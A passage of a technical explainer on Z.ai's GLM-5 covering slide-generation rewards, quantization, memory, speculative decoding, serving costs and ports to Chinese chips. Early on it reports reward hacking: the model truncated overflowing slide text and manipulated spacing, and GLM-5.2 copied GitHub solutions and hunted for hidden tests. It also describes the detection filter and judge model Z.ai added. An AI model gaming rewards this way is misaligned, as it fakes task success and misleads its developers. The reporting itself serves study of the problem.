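| Rendering | The page after a browser lays it out | Width, height and position of each element |
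| Appearance | The finished image | Unusual areas of white space |

The second level measures the rendered page, because HTML that looks correct can still produce a bad one. A text box may have a sensible font and position but contain so much text that it runs off the slide. Z.ai built a service to render pages in large numbers and take these measurements.

The model found ways to earn rewards for the measured layout without making better slides. When the text was too long, it sometimes cut off whatever didn't fit, so the box had the right size but part of the content was missing. It also manipulated the spacing to produce the required dimensions.

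Z.ai closed these loopholes in the renderer so that the measurements reflected the actual layout. The share of pages with the correct 16:9 format rose from 40% to 92% over the whole of training, and far fewer pages overflowed. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show how much the repaired renderer, each reward level or the later fine-tuning contributed. The page format is also close to what the reward measured, so a large gain was to be expected.

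Human judgments are a better test of whether the slides improved. People preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons overall, 65% for appearance, 60% for content and 57.5% for layout. Zeng and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons, but all four percentages are consistent with 40. If there were 40, the overall result would be modest evidence of improvement, and the layout result could easily be chance. GLM-5 also has a different base model from GLM-4.5, so the slide training may not explain all of the difference.

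Z.ai's later coding model GLM-5.2 gamed its rewards more often than GLM-5.1, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. It downloaded solutions from GitHub, searched the file system for hidden tests and used them to write its answers. Z.ai added a filter that flags suspicious commands and a language model that decides whether each flagged command is a shortcut. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains that the system blocks shortcuts by returning dummy data, so the attempt can continue.

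## Memory, number formats and multi-token prediction when the model runs

GLM-5's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes in BF16 and half as much in FP8. No single accelerator has that much memory, so a server has to spread the model over several chips.

SemiAnalysis lists 753.86 billion parameters for GLM-5, including the multi-token prediction (MTP) layer. They take up 1,508 GB at two bytes each and 754 GB at one. At 4 bits they would take up 377 GB, but 4-bit formats also store scales. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per weight and the total to 424 GB. Actual 4-bit files are usually a little larger because their makers leave attention and some other parts at higher precision. A conversation of 202,752 tokens adds about 20 GB of cache.

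Each token uses only a few of the experts, but all of them have to be in the accelerators' own memory because fetching them from elsewhere would be too slow. If a server kept the experts in its ordinary memory and fetched the eight it needed in each layer, it would have to transfer 75 × 8 × 37.7 million = 22.6 billion parameters, or 22.6 GB in FP8, for every token. A PCIe 5.0 link, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the server, carries about 64 GB per second, so the model could generate at most three tokens per second. An Nvidia H200 reads its own memory 75 times as fast as that link can carry data.

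### Which servers can hold the model

The table shows how many chips people use for each format. The Nvidia figures come from SGLang's documentation page, *GLM-5*.

| Accelerator | Memory per chip | Memory of eight | Chips for FP8 | Chips for BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | 16 | 32 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 8 | 16 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 1,440 GB | 8 | 16 |
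| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 2,048 GB | 8 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 4 | 8 |

Ten H100s could hold the FP8 weights, but the software splits each layer evenly between chips, so the next convenient number after eight is 16. Eight B200s are only 68 GB short of holding the BF16 version. SGLang's page also lists eight AMD MI300X chips for BF16, but with 192 GB each, they would have almost no room left for the cache. The published AMD tests used only the AMD chips with more memory.

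The launch commands in Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5*, split the model over eight chips but load the BF16 weights, which don't fit on eight H200s or B200s. The FP8 weights are in a separate repository, GLM-5-FP8.

The memory left after loading the weights determines how many conversations a server can handle. On eight B200s, the cloud company Vultr measured 96 GB of FP8 weights and 69 GB of free memory on each chip, enough for 691,392 tokens. That is 100 KB per token, which matches the expected 90 KB for the compressed keys and values plus 10 KB for the indexer keys. The server can hold 3.4 conversations of maximum length. vLLM's recipe page, *GLM-5*, reports room for 6.4 such conversations on eight MI325Xs and 7.8 on eight MI350Xs, which have 288 GB each.

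In Vultr's setup, all eight chips store the same cache. If each chip handled different conversations, the server could hold roughly 4.6 million tokens, even with a full copy of the attention weights on every chip. SGLang's page recommends this arrangement for servers with many simultaneous users, but advises against it when a few users need fast answers.

### Training the model to tolerate 4-bit weights

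Z.ai prepared GLM-5 for 4-bit weights by using INT4 quantization-aware training (QAT) during supervised fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues give it only two sentences, but the method usually works as follows. The training software keeps a precise version of each weight $w$ and rounds it before the model uses it:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the group's scale. With steps of 0.1, as in the earlier INT4 example, 0.37 becomes 0.4, and the model computes its loss with 0.4. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass ignores the rounding and applies the gradient to the precise weight. If 0.4 is too high, training might lower the precise weight to 0.34, and the model then uses 0.3. Other weights adapt to the rounding errors that remain.

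Quantization-aware training (QAT) works best if the finished model's weights are rounded exactly as they were in training. If the training software rounds a weight of 0.25 down to 0.2 and the conversion software rounds it up to 0.3, the model runs with a weight it never trained with. Small differences in how the two programs calculate the scale can cause the same mismatch in any weight near the halfway point between two steps. If this happened to one weight in 100,000, more than seven million would be off by a full step. Z.ai therefore wrote one quantization program for both training and conversion, so the results are bit-for-bit identical. The program also reduces the time QAT adds to training.

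RL came later and changed the weights again, so it is unclear how much of the benefit remained. Umans AI, a company that hosts models, argues in its blog post *GLM-5.2 NVFP4* that GLM-5's RL ran without the rounding, whereas Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V4 kept it throughout. Zeng and colleagues mention QAT only for fine-tuning, so the claim about GLM-5 is probably right. They publish no scores for GLM-5 in INT4, with or without QAT.

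### Official and community formats

Z.ai's repository offers GLM-5 only in BF16 and FP8, so the 4-bit and smaller versions for Nvidia chips and home computers come from other companies and volunteers. For GLM-5.3, FP8 is the default and BF16 has its own repository, according to vLLM's *GLM-5.3* page.

NVIDIA's *GLM-5-NVFP4* (2026) is a 4-bit version that quantizes only the expert layers. NVIDIA made it by post-training quantization, which converts a finished model without further training. The INT4 training may have helped only partly, because NVFP4 has different steps. Before scaling, its possible values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, while INT4's are evenly spaced. NVIDIA compared its version with the FP8 weights on five tests:

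| Test | What it covers | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exams in many subjects | 85.8 | 86.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 48.8 | 47.8 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 27.4 | 27.5 |

The average loss is under 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. But none of these tests involves hundreds of dependent steps, as GLM-5's agent work does, and small errors could accumulate over a long task.

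Umans AI tested an NVFP4 version of GLM-5.2 by offering it to volunteers for their own coding work from 29 June to 2 July. The model generated over 200 tokens per second, and users were enthusiastic at first. Later, they reported more mistakes than with FP8, and one who had praised the speed switched back after about three hours. Umans AI withdrew the NVFP4 version. These reports are a reason to test NVFP4 on long tasks before relying on it, but they do not measure how much worse it is than FP8, because the users knew which version they had, Umans AI had told them it was skeptical, and it published no success rates.

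For smaller formats, a volunteer known as ubergarm, in *GLM-5-GGUF*, measured perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better).

| Version | Bits per weight | Size | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16.0 | 1,508 GB | 2.630 | – |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 801 GB | 2.630 | 0.02% |
| IQ3_KS | 3.6 | 344 GB | 2.784 | 6% |
| IQ2_KL | 3.0 | 281 GB | 3.022 | 15% |
| smol-IQ2_KS | 2.3 | 221 GB | 3.779 | 44% |
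| smol-IQ1_KT | 1.9 | 182 GB | 4.603 | 75% |

Eight bits cause almost no damage by this measure, but the damage grows quickly below three bits. The test used passages of only 512 tokens, so it doesn't show what happens in long conversations or in code.

Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, reports a similar pattern for GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face. It describes its 4-bit and 5-bit versions as generally lossless and gives "top-1" accuracies of about 82% at 2 bits and 76% at 1 bit. Top-1 accuracy is probably how often the compressed model's most likely next token matches the original's. Many mismatches would be harmless synonyms, but a wrong variable name can break a program.

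### Running it at home

Unsloth's guide, *GLM-5*, lists a 241 GB 2-bit version that runs on a Mac with 256 GB of memory, or on a PC with 256 GB of ordinary memory and a 24 GB graphics card. The PC keeps the experts in ordinary memory, where the processor can run them without sending them to the card. A 1-bit version takes 176 GB, although Unsloth keeps its more important layers at 8 or 16 bits.

The available home speeds are for GLM-5.2, which is almost exactly the same size:

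- A Mac Studio M3 Ultra with 256 GB wrote 21.6 tokens per second with the 1-bit version, according to Unsloth.
- Four linked desktop machines with 128 GB each reached 6.28 with a 4-bit version, according to *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum.
- A PC with an Nvidia RTX 5090 and 384 GB of ordinary memory managed about 4 with a 3-bit version, as SlavikF, in *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*, reports.

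If the model generates 10,000 reasoning tokens before it answers, the wait is about eight minutes on the Mac and 42 minutes on the PC. That may be acceptable for an occasional private question, but an agent that needs fifty such steps would take most of a working day even on the Mac.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

When a model generates text for one user, the chips spend most of each step reading weights and waiting for each other, so much of their computing capacity goes unused. Speculative decoding uses this capacity by having a small draft model predict several tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. GLM-5 uses its multi-token prediction (MTP) layer as the draft model.

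Suppose the main model has just continued "The river burst its" with "banks":

1. The MTP layer combines the main model's last vector with the embedding of "banks" and guesses "and". It runs twice more, building on its own output, and guesses "flooded" and "the".
2. The main model processes "banks and flooded the" in parallel, as in prefill, and makes its own prediction after each word.
3. The main model also predicts "and" and "flooded", but then "several" where the MTP layer guessed "the". The software keeps the two correct guesses, adds "several" and deletes the cache entry for "the".

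One pass of the main model has produced three tokens instead of one. If the first guess had been wrong, the pass would still have produced one token, the main model's own.

Models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the software needs a rule for accepting a guess. If the main model gives a guessed token $x$ the probability $p(x)$ and the draft model gives it $q(x)$, the software accepts it with probability:

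$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

If the main model gives a drafted token a probability of 0.3 and the draft model gives it 0.6, the method accepts the token half the time. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the main model did. Every token has exactly the same overall probability as if the main model were generating alone, so the method saves time without lowering quality.

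### Three training steps with one layer

Training a model to predict three extra tokens would normally take three MTP layers. Each has about 10 billion parameters in GLM-5 and needs its own cache. DeepSeek trained only one for DeepSeek-V3 and ran it repeatedly at inference. On the second run, the layer takes its own output as input, which never happened in training, so its second prediction is less reliable.

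Zeng and colleagues trained GLM-5 with three MTP steps that share one layer's parameters. The layer learns to predict from its own output, but takes up no more memory than DeepSeek's MTP layer when the model runs. Sharing saves about 20 billion parameters, or 40 GB in BF16, compared with three separate layers.

With four speculative steps, GLM-5 had an average accept length of 2.76 tokens, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Accept length normally includes the main model's own token, so GLM-5 produced 8% more tokens per pass. If every guessed token had the same chance of being right, that chance would be about 70% for GLM-5 and 66% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

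The prompts are private, and the comparison is between two different models. Testing GLM-5 with and without the shared training would show how much of the gain comes from sharing. Accept length also depends heavily on the text. With three guesses per pass, vLLM's developers measured accept lengths of 2.74 and 2.95 on two short answers, while SGLang's developers measured about 3.5 on random benchmark prompts. Z.ai has since improved the layer, and its repository reports accept lengths up to 20% longer for GLM-5.2. vLLM's *GLM-5.2* page allows up to five guesses per pass.

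The speedup is smaller than the accept length, because guessing takes time and checking more tokens means reading more experts. SemiAnalysis (2026) measured it on eight B200s with the FP8 weights, 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output:

| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second per user, without MTP | With MTP | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.3 | 100.9 | 1.86× |
| 16 | 36.7 | 56.9 | 1.55× |
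| 64 | 18.4 | 23.6 | 1.28× |
| 256 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 1.11× |

When the chips serve many requests, they have less spare capacity, and each wrong guess takes time from another user. On four MI355Xs with 128 requests, MTP lowered total throughput by 8%.

### Software and recommended setup

Z.ai's model card lists five programs for running GLM-5: vLLM (version 0.19.0 or later), SGLang (0.5.10), KTransformers (0.5.3), Transformers and xLLM (0.8.0). vLLM and SGLang are for servers with many users. KTransformers splits the work between GPUs and CPUs, and xLLM is mainly for Huawei's Ascend chips. The card gives the Transformers version as 0.5.4, probably a typo for 5.4, since vLLM's recipe specifies 5.4.0.

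MLX, Apple's framework for running models on Macs, is not on the list. Unsloth's guide instead uses llama.cpp, which supports Mac graphics chips by default. The model also runs on TensorRT LLM, Nvidia's own server software. Nvidia's *Deployment Guide for GLM-5 on TensorRT LLM* covers eight B200s and lists multi-token prediction (MTP) as supported with FP8 but not with NVFP4.

For most operators, the standard setup is the FP8 version on eight H200s, with each layer split across all eight and MTP guessing three tokens per pass. vLLM's recipe now requires version 0.24.0, or 0.32.0 on AMD chips, so the minimum version on the model card is out of date. Operators who combine MTP with tool calls need vLLM's latest development version. SGLang's page still lists speculative decoding as unsupported on AMD chips, but vLLM's developers and SemiAnalysis have both run it there. SGLang also has an optional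 IndexCache setting that skips about half of GLM-5's indexers but slightly reduces accuracy.

### Independent measurements of speed and cost

The most detailed independent figures come from InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis reruns as software improves. It compares chips at the same speed per user, since a chip can always process more tokens in total if each user waits longer. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for GLM-5* gives these results as of 24 August 2026, at 50 tokens per second per user, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output:

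| Chip | Precision | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | FP4 | 2,988 | $0.21 |
| Nvidia B200 | FP4 | 2,792 | $0.17 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | FP4 | 1,553 | $0.33 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | FP4 | 1,482 | $0.43 |
| AMD MI355X | FP8 | 967 | $0.43 |

These figures count both input and output tokens, and processing an input token costs much less than generating an output token. If the whole cost were assigned to output tokens, a million of them would cost about $1.50 on the B200.

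Much of Nvidia's lead over AMD in this table comes from the number format. At nearly the same speed per user, with FP8 on both chips, the B200 processes 1,287 tokens per second and the MI355X processes 957, according to SemiAnalysis. These figures are more relevant than the table's for an operator who doesn't trust 4-bit weights for long tasks.

The FP8 ranking has also changed within months. On 20 May, the MI355X was cheaper at most speeds. At 18 tokens per second per user, the B200 cost 1.41 times as much, so the MI355X was 29% cheaper, not 40% as SemiAnalysis writes. SemiAnalysis' later *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*, which uses July prices, shows the B200 as cheaper again, at $0.27 against $0.30 at 32 tokens per second per user. The published figures imply that the B200's throughput at that speed rose by over 20% and its hourly price fell by about 11%, while the MI355X barely changed.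 The later results combine GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, which should make no difference because the two have the same architecture.

The older H200 is slower than the MI355X and costs more per token. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Chip comparison* reports that in FP8, at 68 tokens per second per user, the H200 processes 434 tokens per second per chip at $0.78 per million tokens, while the MI355X processes 747 at $0.56. SGLang's developers tested eight H200s with shorter texts and measured 118 output tokens per second for a single user. With 100 users, the total rose to 1,215, but half of the requests waited more than 21 seconds for their first token.

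## How GLM-5 was adapted to Chinese accelerators

Z.ai has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so it has a strong reason to make its models run on Chinese chips as well as Nvidia's. The technical report, *GLM-5*, states that Z.ai adapted the model "from the first day" to seven Chinese chip platforms: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. The report calls this adaptation "full-stack", but the work it describes is all for running the finished model, not training it, and it gives details only for Ascend.

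### Why another chip needs new software

Any chip with enough memory can store GLM-5's weights, but the software that computes with them is harder to adapt. A program such as vLLM breaks each layer into operations, such as matrix multiplication or softmax. For each operation, the chip runs a kernel, a small program written for that type of chip. Engineers write most kernels for language models in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and tune them to the memory and computing units of Nvidia's chips.

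An Ascend chip can't run CUDA kernels. It also divides work differently from an Nvidia chip, with Cube units for matrix multiplication and Vector units for most other arithmetic. Developers may therefore have to restructure a kernel that is fast on an Nvidia chip as well as translate it.

Chipmakers already have kernels for common operations, so the work of adapting a model depends on which of its operations are new. BestHub's *Unlocking 8‑Hour Autonomous Coding*, an article on Baidu's Kunlun chips, explains that Baidu can support a model on its release day if the model has no new operations. Otherwise, engineers have to write the missing kernels first. GLM-5's most unusual operations belong to DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which scores all the tokens so far and then reads 2,048 scattered ones. DeepSeek had released a model with DSA months earlier, so chipmakers that supported that model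 could probably reuse much of their work.

Developers don't always have to write kernels from scratch. Moore Threads says its MUSA platform is compatible with CUDA source code, so developers can recompile existing kernels. FlagOS, an open-source project for running models on different chips, writes its kernels in the Triton language and compiles them for several kinds of hardware. Ported kernels can still be slow until someone tunes them.

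### What is known about each platform

| Platform | Hardware | Number format | Software | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | Atlas 800 A3 and A2 servers | W4A8, INT8, BF16 | vLLM Ascend, SGLang, xLLM | 12 February 2026 |
| Moore Threads | MTT S5000 | FP8 | SGLang | 12 February 2026 |
| Hygon | DCU | – | DTK | 11 February 2026 |
| Kunlunxin | P800 | INT8 | vLLM, SGLang | Release day |
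| Cambricon | Z.ai's claim only | – | – | – |
| MetaX | Z.ai's claim only | – | – | – |
| Enflame | Z.ai's claim only | – | – | – |

Z.ai's list is the table's only source for the last three platforms, although the chipmakers may have published their own details. There is better evidence of MetaX support for a later model, since FlagOS has run GLM-5.2 on MetaX's C550 chip.

Moore Threads adapted GLM-5 to its MTT S5000 using SGLang and the chip's built-in FP8 support, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore's thread MTT S5000 pioneered the adaptation of GLM-5* (2026). Hygon promises "high throughput and low latency" but gives no figures in its announcement, which appears in GMT8 Press' *Hai Guang Information's DCU completes the first launch synchronous adaptation* (2026). DTK, the software in the table, is Hygon's own. Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *Deploying GLM-5 on Baidu Kunlun P800 XPU with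 vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin* includes the commands for running the model on that chip. These announcements are good evidence that GLM-5 ran on the chips, but not that it ran fast.

The evidence for Ascend is much better, because outsiders can follow the published instructions. vLLM Ascend is a plug-in that lets vLLM use Ascend chips. Its guide, *GLM-5/GLM-5.1*, includes a sample answer with a timestamp corresponding to 21:34 Beijing time on 12 February. If the timestamp is genuine, GLM-5 was running on Ascend by the evening of its release. openEuler (2026), an open-source operating system project, published a tutorial two weeks later.

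### Fitting GLM-5 on one Ascend server

An Atlas 800 A3 server has eight Ascend processors with 128 GB of memory each. Software treats each processor as two devices, so the guides list the server as 16 × 64 GB, or 1,024 GB in all. The BF16 weights take up 1,508 GB, so they don't fit on one server.

Zeng and colleagues therefore used W4A8 for the experts, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and W8A8 for attention and the ordinary networks. The experts hold nearly all the parameters, so this mixture is almost as small as a pure 4-bit model. SGLang's commands for GLM-5.1, which has the same architecture, leave the multi-token prediction (MTP) layer unquantized. Assuming the same for GLM-5, the sum is:

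| Part | Parameters | Bits | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 727.6 billion | 4 | 363.8 GB |
| Rest of the main model | 16.3 billion | 8 | 16.3 GB |
| MTP layer | 10.0 billion | 16 | 19.9 GB |
| Total | 753.9 billion | | 400 GB |

The scales add less than 1 GB because Z.ai uses one per output channel (a row of a weight matrix). Keeping the routers and embeddings at 16 bits would add about 2 GB.

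The size of a GLM-5.3 version for Nvidia chips supports this estimate. *GLM-5.3-W4A8* gives it as 372 GB, down from 704 GB in FP8. Both figures seem to be in binary gigabytes, which would make the smaller one 399 GB in the units used here.

vLLM Ascend has a command for running the 8-bit version of GLM-5 on a single server, although Zeng and colleagues present W4A8 as the way to fit the model on one. The main difference between the two versions is how much memory they leave for conversations. The commands for both let vLLM use 95% of each device's memory, or 60.8 GB.

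| Version | Servers | Weights per device | Memory left per device | Context in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W4A8 | 1 | 25 GB | 36 GB | 200,000 |
| W8A8 | 1 | 47 GB | 14 GB | 40,960 |
| W8A8 | 2 | 24 GB | 37 GB | 200,000 |
| BF16 | 2 | 47 GB | 14 GB | 8,192 |

The single-server commands split every layer across all 16 devices, so each device needs its own copy of the compressed cache. At about 100 KB per token, a conversation of 200,000 tokens takes 20 GB on every device. That fits in memory alongside the 4-bit weights but not the 8-bit ones. The W4A8 command accepts up to eight requests at once, but by this estimate only one could be that long. The context lengths are settings in example commands, not measured limits, and the one for BF16 looks lower than necessary.

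The W4A8 version can run on one older Atlas 800 A2 server, which has eight devices with 64 GB each. The weights take up about 50 GB per device, and vLLM Ascend limits this setup to two requests of 32,768 tokens. The project's Chinese page, *GLM-5 与 GLM-5.1*, instead lists two A2 servers for W4A8, which is safer for longer conversations.

### Rounding the weights without losing accuracy

Z.ai converted the finished model with msModelSlim, a quantization tool for Ascend. Z.ai's *GLM-5 x Ascend* (2026), an article on the investment platform Futu, describes the process. The tool first rotates the vectors to reduce outliers, because the largest number in a vector sets the step size for every number in that vector.

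Suppose a vector is (8, 0.4, −0.2, 0.2). INT8 divides the range up to 8 into 127 steps of 0.063, so the small numbers get only a few steps each. The QuaRot method multiplies the vector by a Hadamard matrix $H$, whose entries all have the same size:

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H\begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ 0.4 \\ -0.2 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.2 \\ 3.6 \\ 4.2 \\ 4.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

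The largest number is now 4.2, so the steps shrink to 0.033. The effect is stronger in longer vectors. In one of GLM-5's vectors of 6,144 numbers, a single outlier could shrink by a factor of up to 78. The tool applies the opposite rotation to the weights, so the result stays the same before rounding:

$$Wx = (WH^{\top})(Hx)$$

The second method that Zeng and colleagues name, Flex_AWQ_SSZ, calibrates the scales. It takes part of its name from AWQ, which enlarges the weights that multiply large activations and shrinks those activations to match, so rounding errors fall mostly on weights that matter less. Operators can also keep sensitive parts, such as the routers, at higher precision.

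During supervised fine-tuning, Z.ai trained GLM-5 to tolerate INT4 rounding. This may help less here because the rotation makes each weight a mixture of many original ones, so the tool rounds different numbers from those Z.ai rounded in training.

Zeng and colleagues report no "significant accuracy loss" but give no scores. FlagOS tested W4A8 weights, made with QuaRot, on Ascend and measured 82.32% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 86.0% for GLM-5 in the technical report. The test has 198 questions, so the difference is about seven answers and could be due to chance. FlagOS also used its own software, which may have affected the result. On the mathematics test AIME, FlagOS reports 96.67% and Z.ai 92.7%, but these scores can't be used to measure accuracy loss because FlagOS used the 2024 problems and Z.ai used those from 2026.

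*GLM-5.3-W4A8* showed no measurable loss on GPQA Diamond compared with FP8. It uses FP8 activations and a separate scale for every 128 weights, so this result is only indirect evidence about the Ascend version. As with NVFP4, none of these tests involves long agent tasks.

### Three fused kernels

Running each operation as a separate kernel wastes time because the chip writes every intermediate result to memory and reads it back for the next step. A fused kernel combines several operations. Z.ai describes three fused kernels it introduced for GLM-5 on Ascend.

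The first kernel, Lightning Indexer, performs the whole scoring step of DSA, including selecting the top 2,048 tokens. At a context of 202,752 tokens, the indexer's 32 heads produce about 6.5 million scores per layer, or 13 MB at 16 bits each. Separate kernels would write those scores to memory and read them back more than once. The fused kernel can also load the next keys while it computes scores for the current ones.

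Sparse Flash Attention then reads the selected tokens and computes attention over them. Their cache entries take only 2.4 MB per layer, but they are scattered across the cache in pieces of about 1 KB, which slows reading. The kernel hides some of this delay by collecting entries while it computes attention.

MLAPO (Multi-head Latent Attention Pre-processing Optimization) handles the preparation before both steps, including compressing queries, keys and values. It merges 13 small operations into one and uses the Vector and Cube units in parallel. Over 78 layers, this replaces 1,014 kernels per pass with 78. Small operations benefit most from fusion because starting a kernel can take as long as the calculation.

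Z.ai doesn't report how much time each kernel saves. It is also unclear whether all three run in the single-server setup. The 8-bit command in vLLM Ascend's guide turns MLAPO on, while the W4A8 command doesn't include a setting for it.

### Keeping the chips busy between steps

Z.ai also adapted the inference engines vLLM Ascend and SGLang to reduce the time chips spend waiting for the server's CPU or for each other. Such waiting limits the benefit of fast kernels. Most of the techniques Z.ai used also exist on Nvidia hardware, but they needed support for Ascend.

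Asynchronous scheduling is meant to shorten the pause between tokens. Normally, the server copies the chosen token from the accelerator to the CPU before the CPU prepares the next step. If the accelerator needs 40 ms per step and the CPU another 5 ms, each step takes 45 ms. vLLM Ascend prepares the next step while the current one is running, which could bring the time per step close to 40 ms.

Caching avoids repeated computation when requests begin with the same text. SGLang's RadixCache stores conversations in a tree, so requests that begin with the same instructions can share one set of cache entries. vLLM's prefix cache can also move entries to the server's ordinary memory. If a developer pauses during a long coding session, this can free space on the accelerators without forcing the server to process the whole conversation again when the developer returns.

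For larger deployments, Z.ai assigns attention for different conversations to different devices, which avoids duplicate caches, and spreads the experts over all of them. This would normally require a full copy of the attention weights on every device. The largest of these weights, the output projections, have 7.9 billion parameters across all layers, or 7.9 GB at 8 bits. Z.ai therefore splits the output projections between devices with fast connections. With 16 devices, each would store about 0.5 GB of them.

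The recommended vLLM Ascend setup for a single server instead splits attention across all 16 devices. The devices must then add up their partial results, usually with AllReduce, an operation that gives every device the complete sum. FlashComm, an optimization built into vLLM Ascend, divides this into two steps. Each device first receives the sum for only its share of the tokens and does some of the following work on that share, so the devices don't all repeat the same calculations. They then exchange the results.

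SGLang further reduces waiting by computing the indexer's queries, keys and weights in parallel. It can also split requests into two small batches, so that the chips compute attention for one batch while vectors from the other travel to and from the experts.

Both programs support MTP. vLLM Ascend's commands use three guesses per pass, the same as the standard setup on Nvidia chips. The software took some time to mature. The first W4A8 weights in the openEuler tutorial came without the MTP layer, and SGLang's guide for GLM-5 on Ascend still lists separate servers for prefill and decoding as "Not tested yet". SGLang's later guide for GLM-5.1 includes several such setups.

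### One Chinese server against two Nvidia servers

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GLM-5 on a single Chinese node performs comparably to "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves deployment costs for long sequences. They don't name the chip in the comparison or give throughput, latency or price figures.

*GLM-5 x Ascend* compares the Atlas server with "dual H100 setups". This probably means two servers with eight H100s each, which is what GLM-5 requires in FP8. It can't mean two H100 chips, because they have 160 GB between them and the W4A8 weights need 400 GB. "Dual-GPU" may be a poor translation of "two GPU servers".

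If so, the comparison may depend more on the number format than on the chips. In W4A8, GLM-5 would also fit on one server with eight H100s, taking up 50 of each chip's 80 GB. *GLM-5.3-W4A8* shows that this is practical, since it runs on Nvidia's H20, which is from the same generation as the H100. A fair test would compare one Ascend server with one H100 server, both using W4A8.

The halved cost could come from the same difference, though the technical report doesn't state a baseline. If an Atlas server and an H100 server cost the same, using one instead of two saves 50%. The figure could also refer to Ascend alone. In vLLM Ascend's guide, a 200,000-token context requires two servers in 8 bits but only one in W4A8. Elsewhere in the report, Zeng and colleagues credit DSA with halving the GPU cost of long contexts, so the 50% might include that saving.

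The closest available speed figures are for GLM-5.1, which should perform the same because it has the same architecture. SGLang lists recommended W4A8 settings for Atlas 800I A3 servers, along with the time per output token:

| Input and output tokens | Servers | Time per token | Speed per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 + 1,500 | 2 | 50 ms | 20 tokens per second |
| 64K + 1K | 4 | 20 ms | 50 tokens per second |
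| 64K + 1K | 4 | 50 ms | 20 tokens per second |
| 128K + 1K | 4 | 50 ms | 20 tokens per second |

The server counts assume eight cards per server, which is consistent with the commands. The first setup handles up to 128 requests at once. If it generated text for all of them continuously, its two servers would produce 2,560 tokens per second, or 1,280 each. The actual rate must be lower because the same servers also process the prompts.

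By comparison, SGLang's developers measured 1,215 output tokens per second on eight H200s with 100 users and shorter texts. An Atlas server might therefore come fairly close to an H200 server when serving many users. Two H100 servers should be faster than one H200 server on such work, so the result doesn't confirm Z.ai's claim.

Ascend looks slower for a single user. In SGLang's test of the 20 ms setting, four Ascend servers handled one request at 50 tokens per second, while eight H200s reached 118. This gap overstates the difference between the chips, because the Ascend test used a 64K prompt and its command doesn't turn on MTP, while the H200 test probably used MTP.

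These figures make it plausible that one Atlas server can replace two H100 servers for some uses, mainly where an operator would need the second H100 server because of GLM-5's size. They don't show that an Ascend chip matches an H100. The H100 is also an old baseline, since the fastest results for GLM-5 come from Nvidia's B200 and B300.

### Serving users after the launch

*GLM-5 x Ascend*, published a day after GLM-5's launch, reports that domestic chip clusters handled the sudden traffic, with an "emergency capacity expansion". This implies that Z.ai didn't have enough computing capacity ready. Its staged release is consistent with a shortage, since only subscribers on the most expensive plan got GLM-5 immediately.

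The article doesn't give the number of chips or the share of requests they handled, and it is partly an advertisement for Z.ai's work with Huawei. It still goes further than a chipmaker's launch-day announcement because it describes paying customers using the model, not just a successful test.

### Later models on Chinese chips

Hygon announced support for GLM-5.1, a later Z.ai model, on 8 April, according to GMT8 Press' *Sea Light DCU completes Day-0 adaptation of flagship model GLM-5.1* (2026). That was one day after the release date in Z.ai's notes. Baidu ran GLM-5.1 on separate Kunlun servers for prefill and decoding, and split texts longer than 128K tokens between chips. Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT can run the model with both weights and activations in a 4-bit floating-point format, according to vLLM Ascend's *GLM-5 & GLM-5.1*.

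According to vLLM Ascend's documentation, GLM-5.2 runs on one Atlas 800 A3 server in 8 bits or on two in BF16. A server that can hold the weights may still be unable to handle the model's full context. The compressed cache for a million tokens takes 94 GB at 16 bits, more than the 64 GB on any one device, so the software would have to split the cache between devices.

FlagOS adapted GLM-5.2 to four other chips: the Moore Threads S5000, MetaX C550, Hygon BW1000 and T-Head 810E. T-Head is Alibaba's chip company and wasn't among Z.ai's original seven platforms. FlagOS reports that GLM-5.2 scored 67.2 on the reasoning test MuSR when run on two servers with eight S5000 cards each, and 69.2 on Nvidia chips. MuSR has about 750 questions, so the two-point gap could be due to chance.

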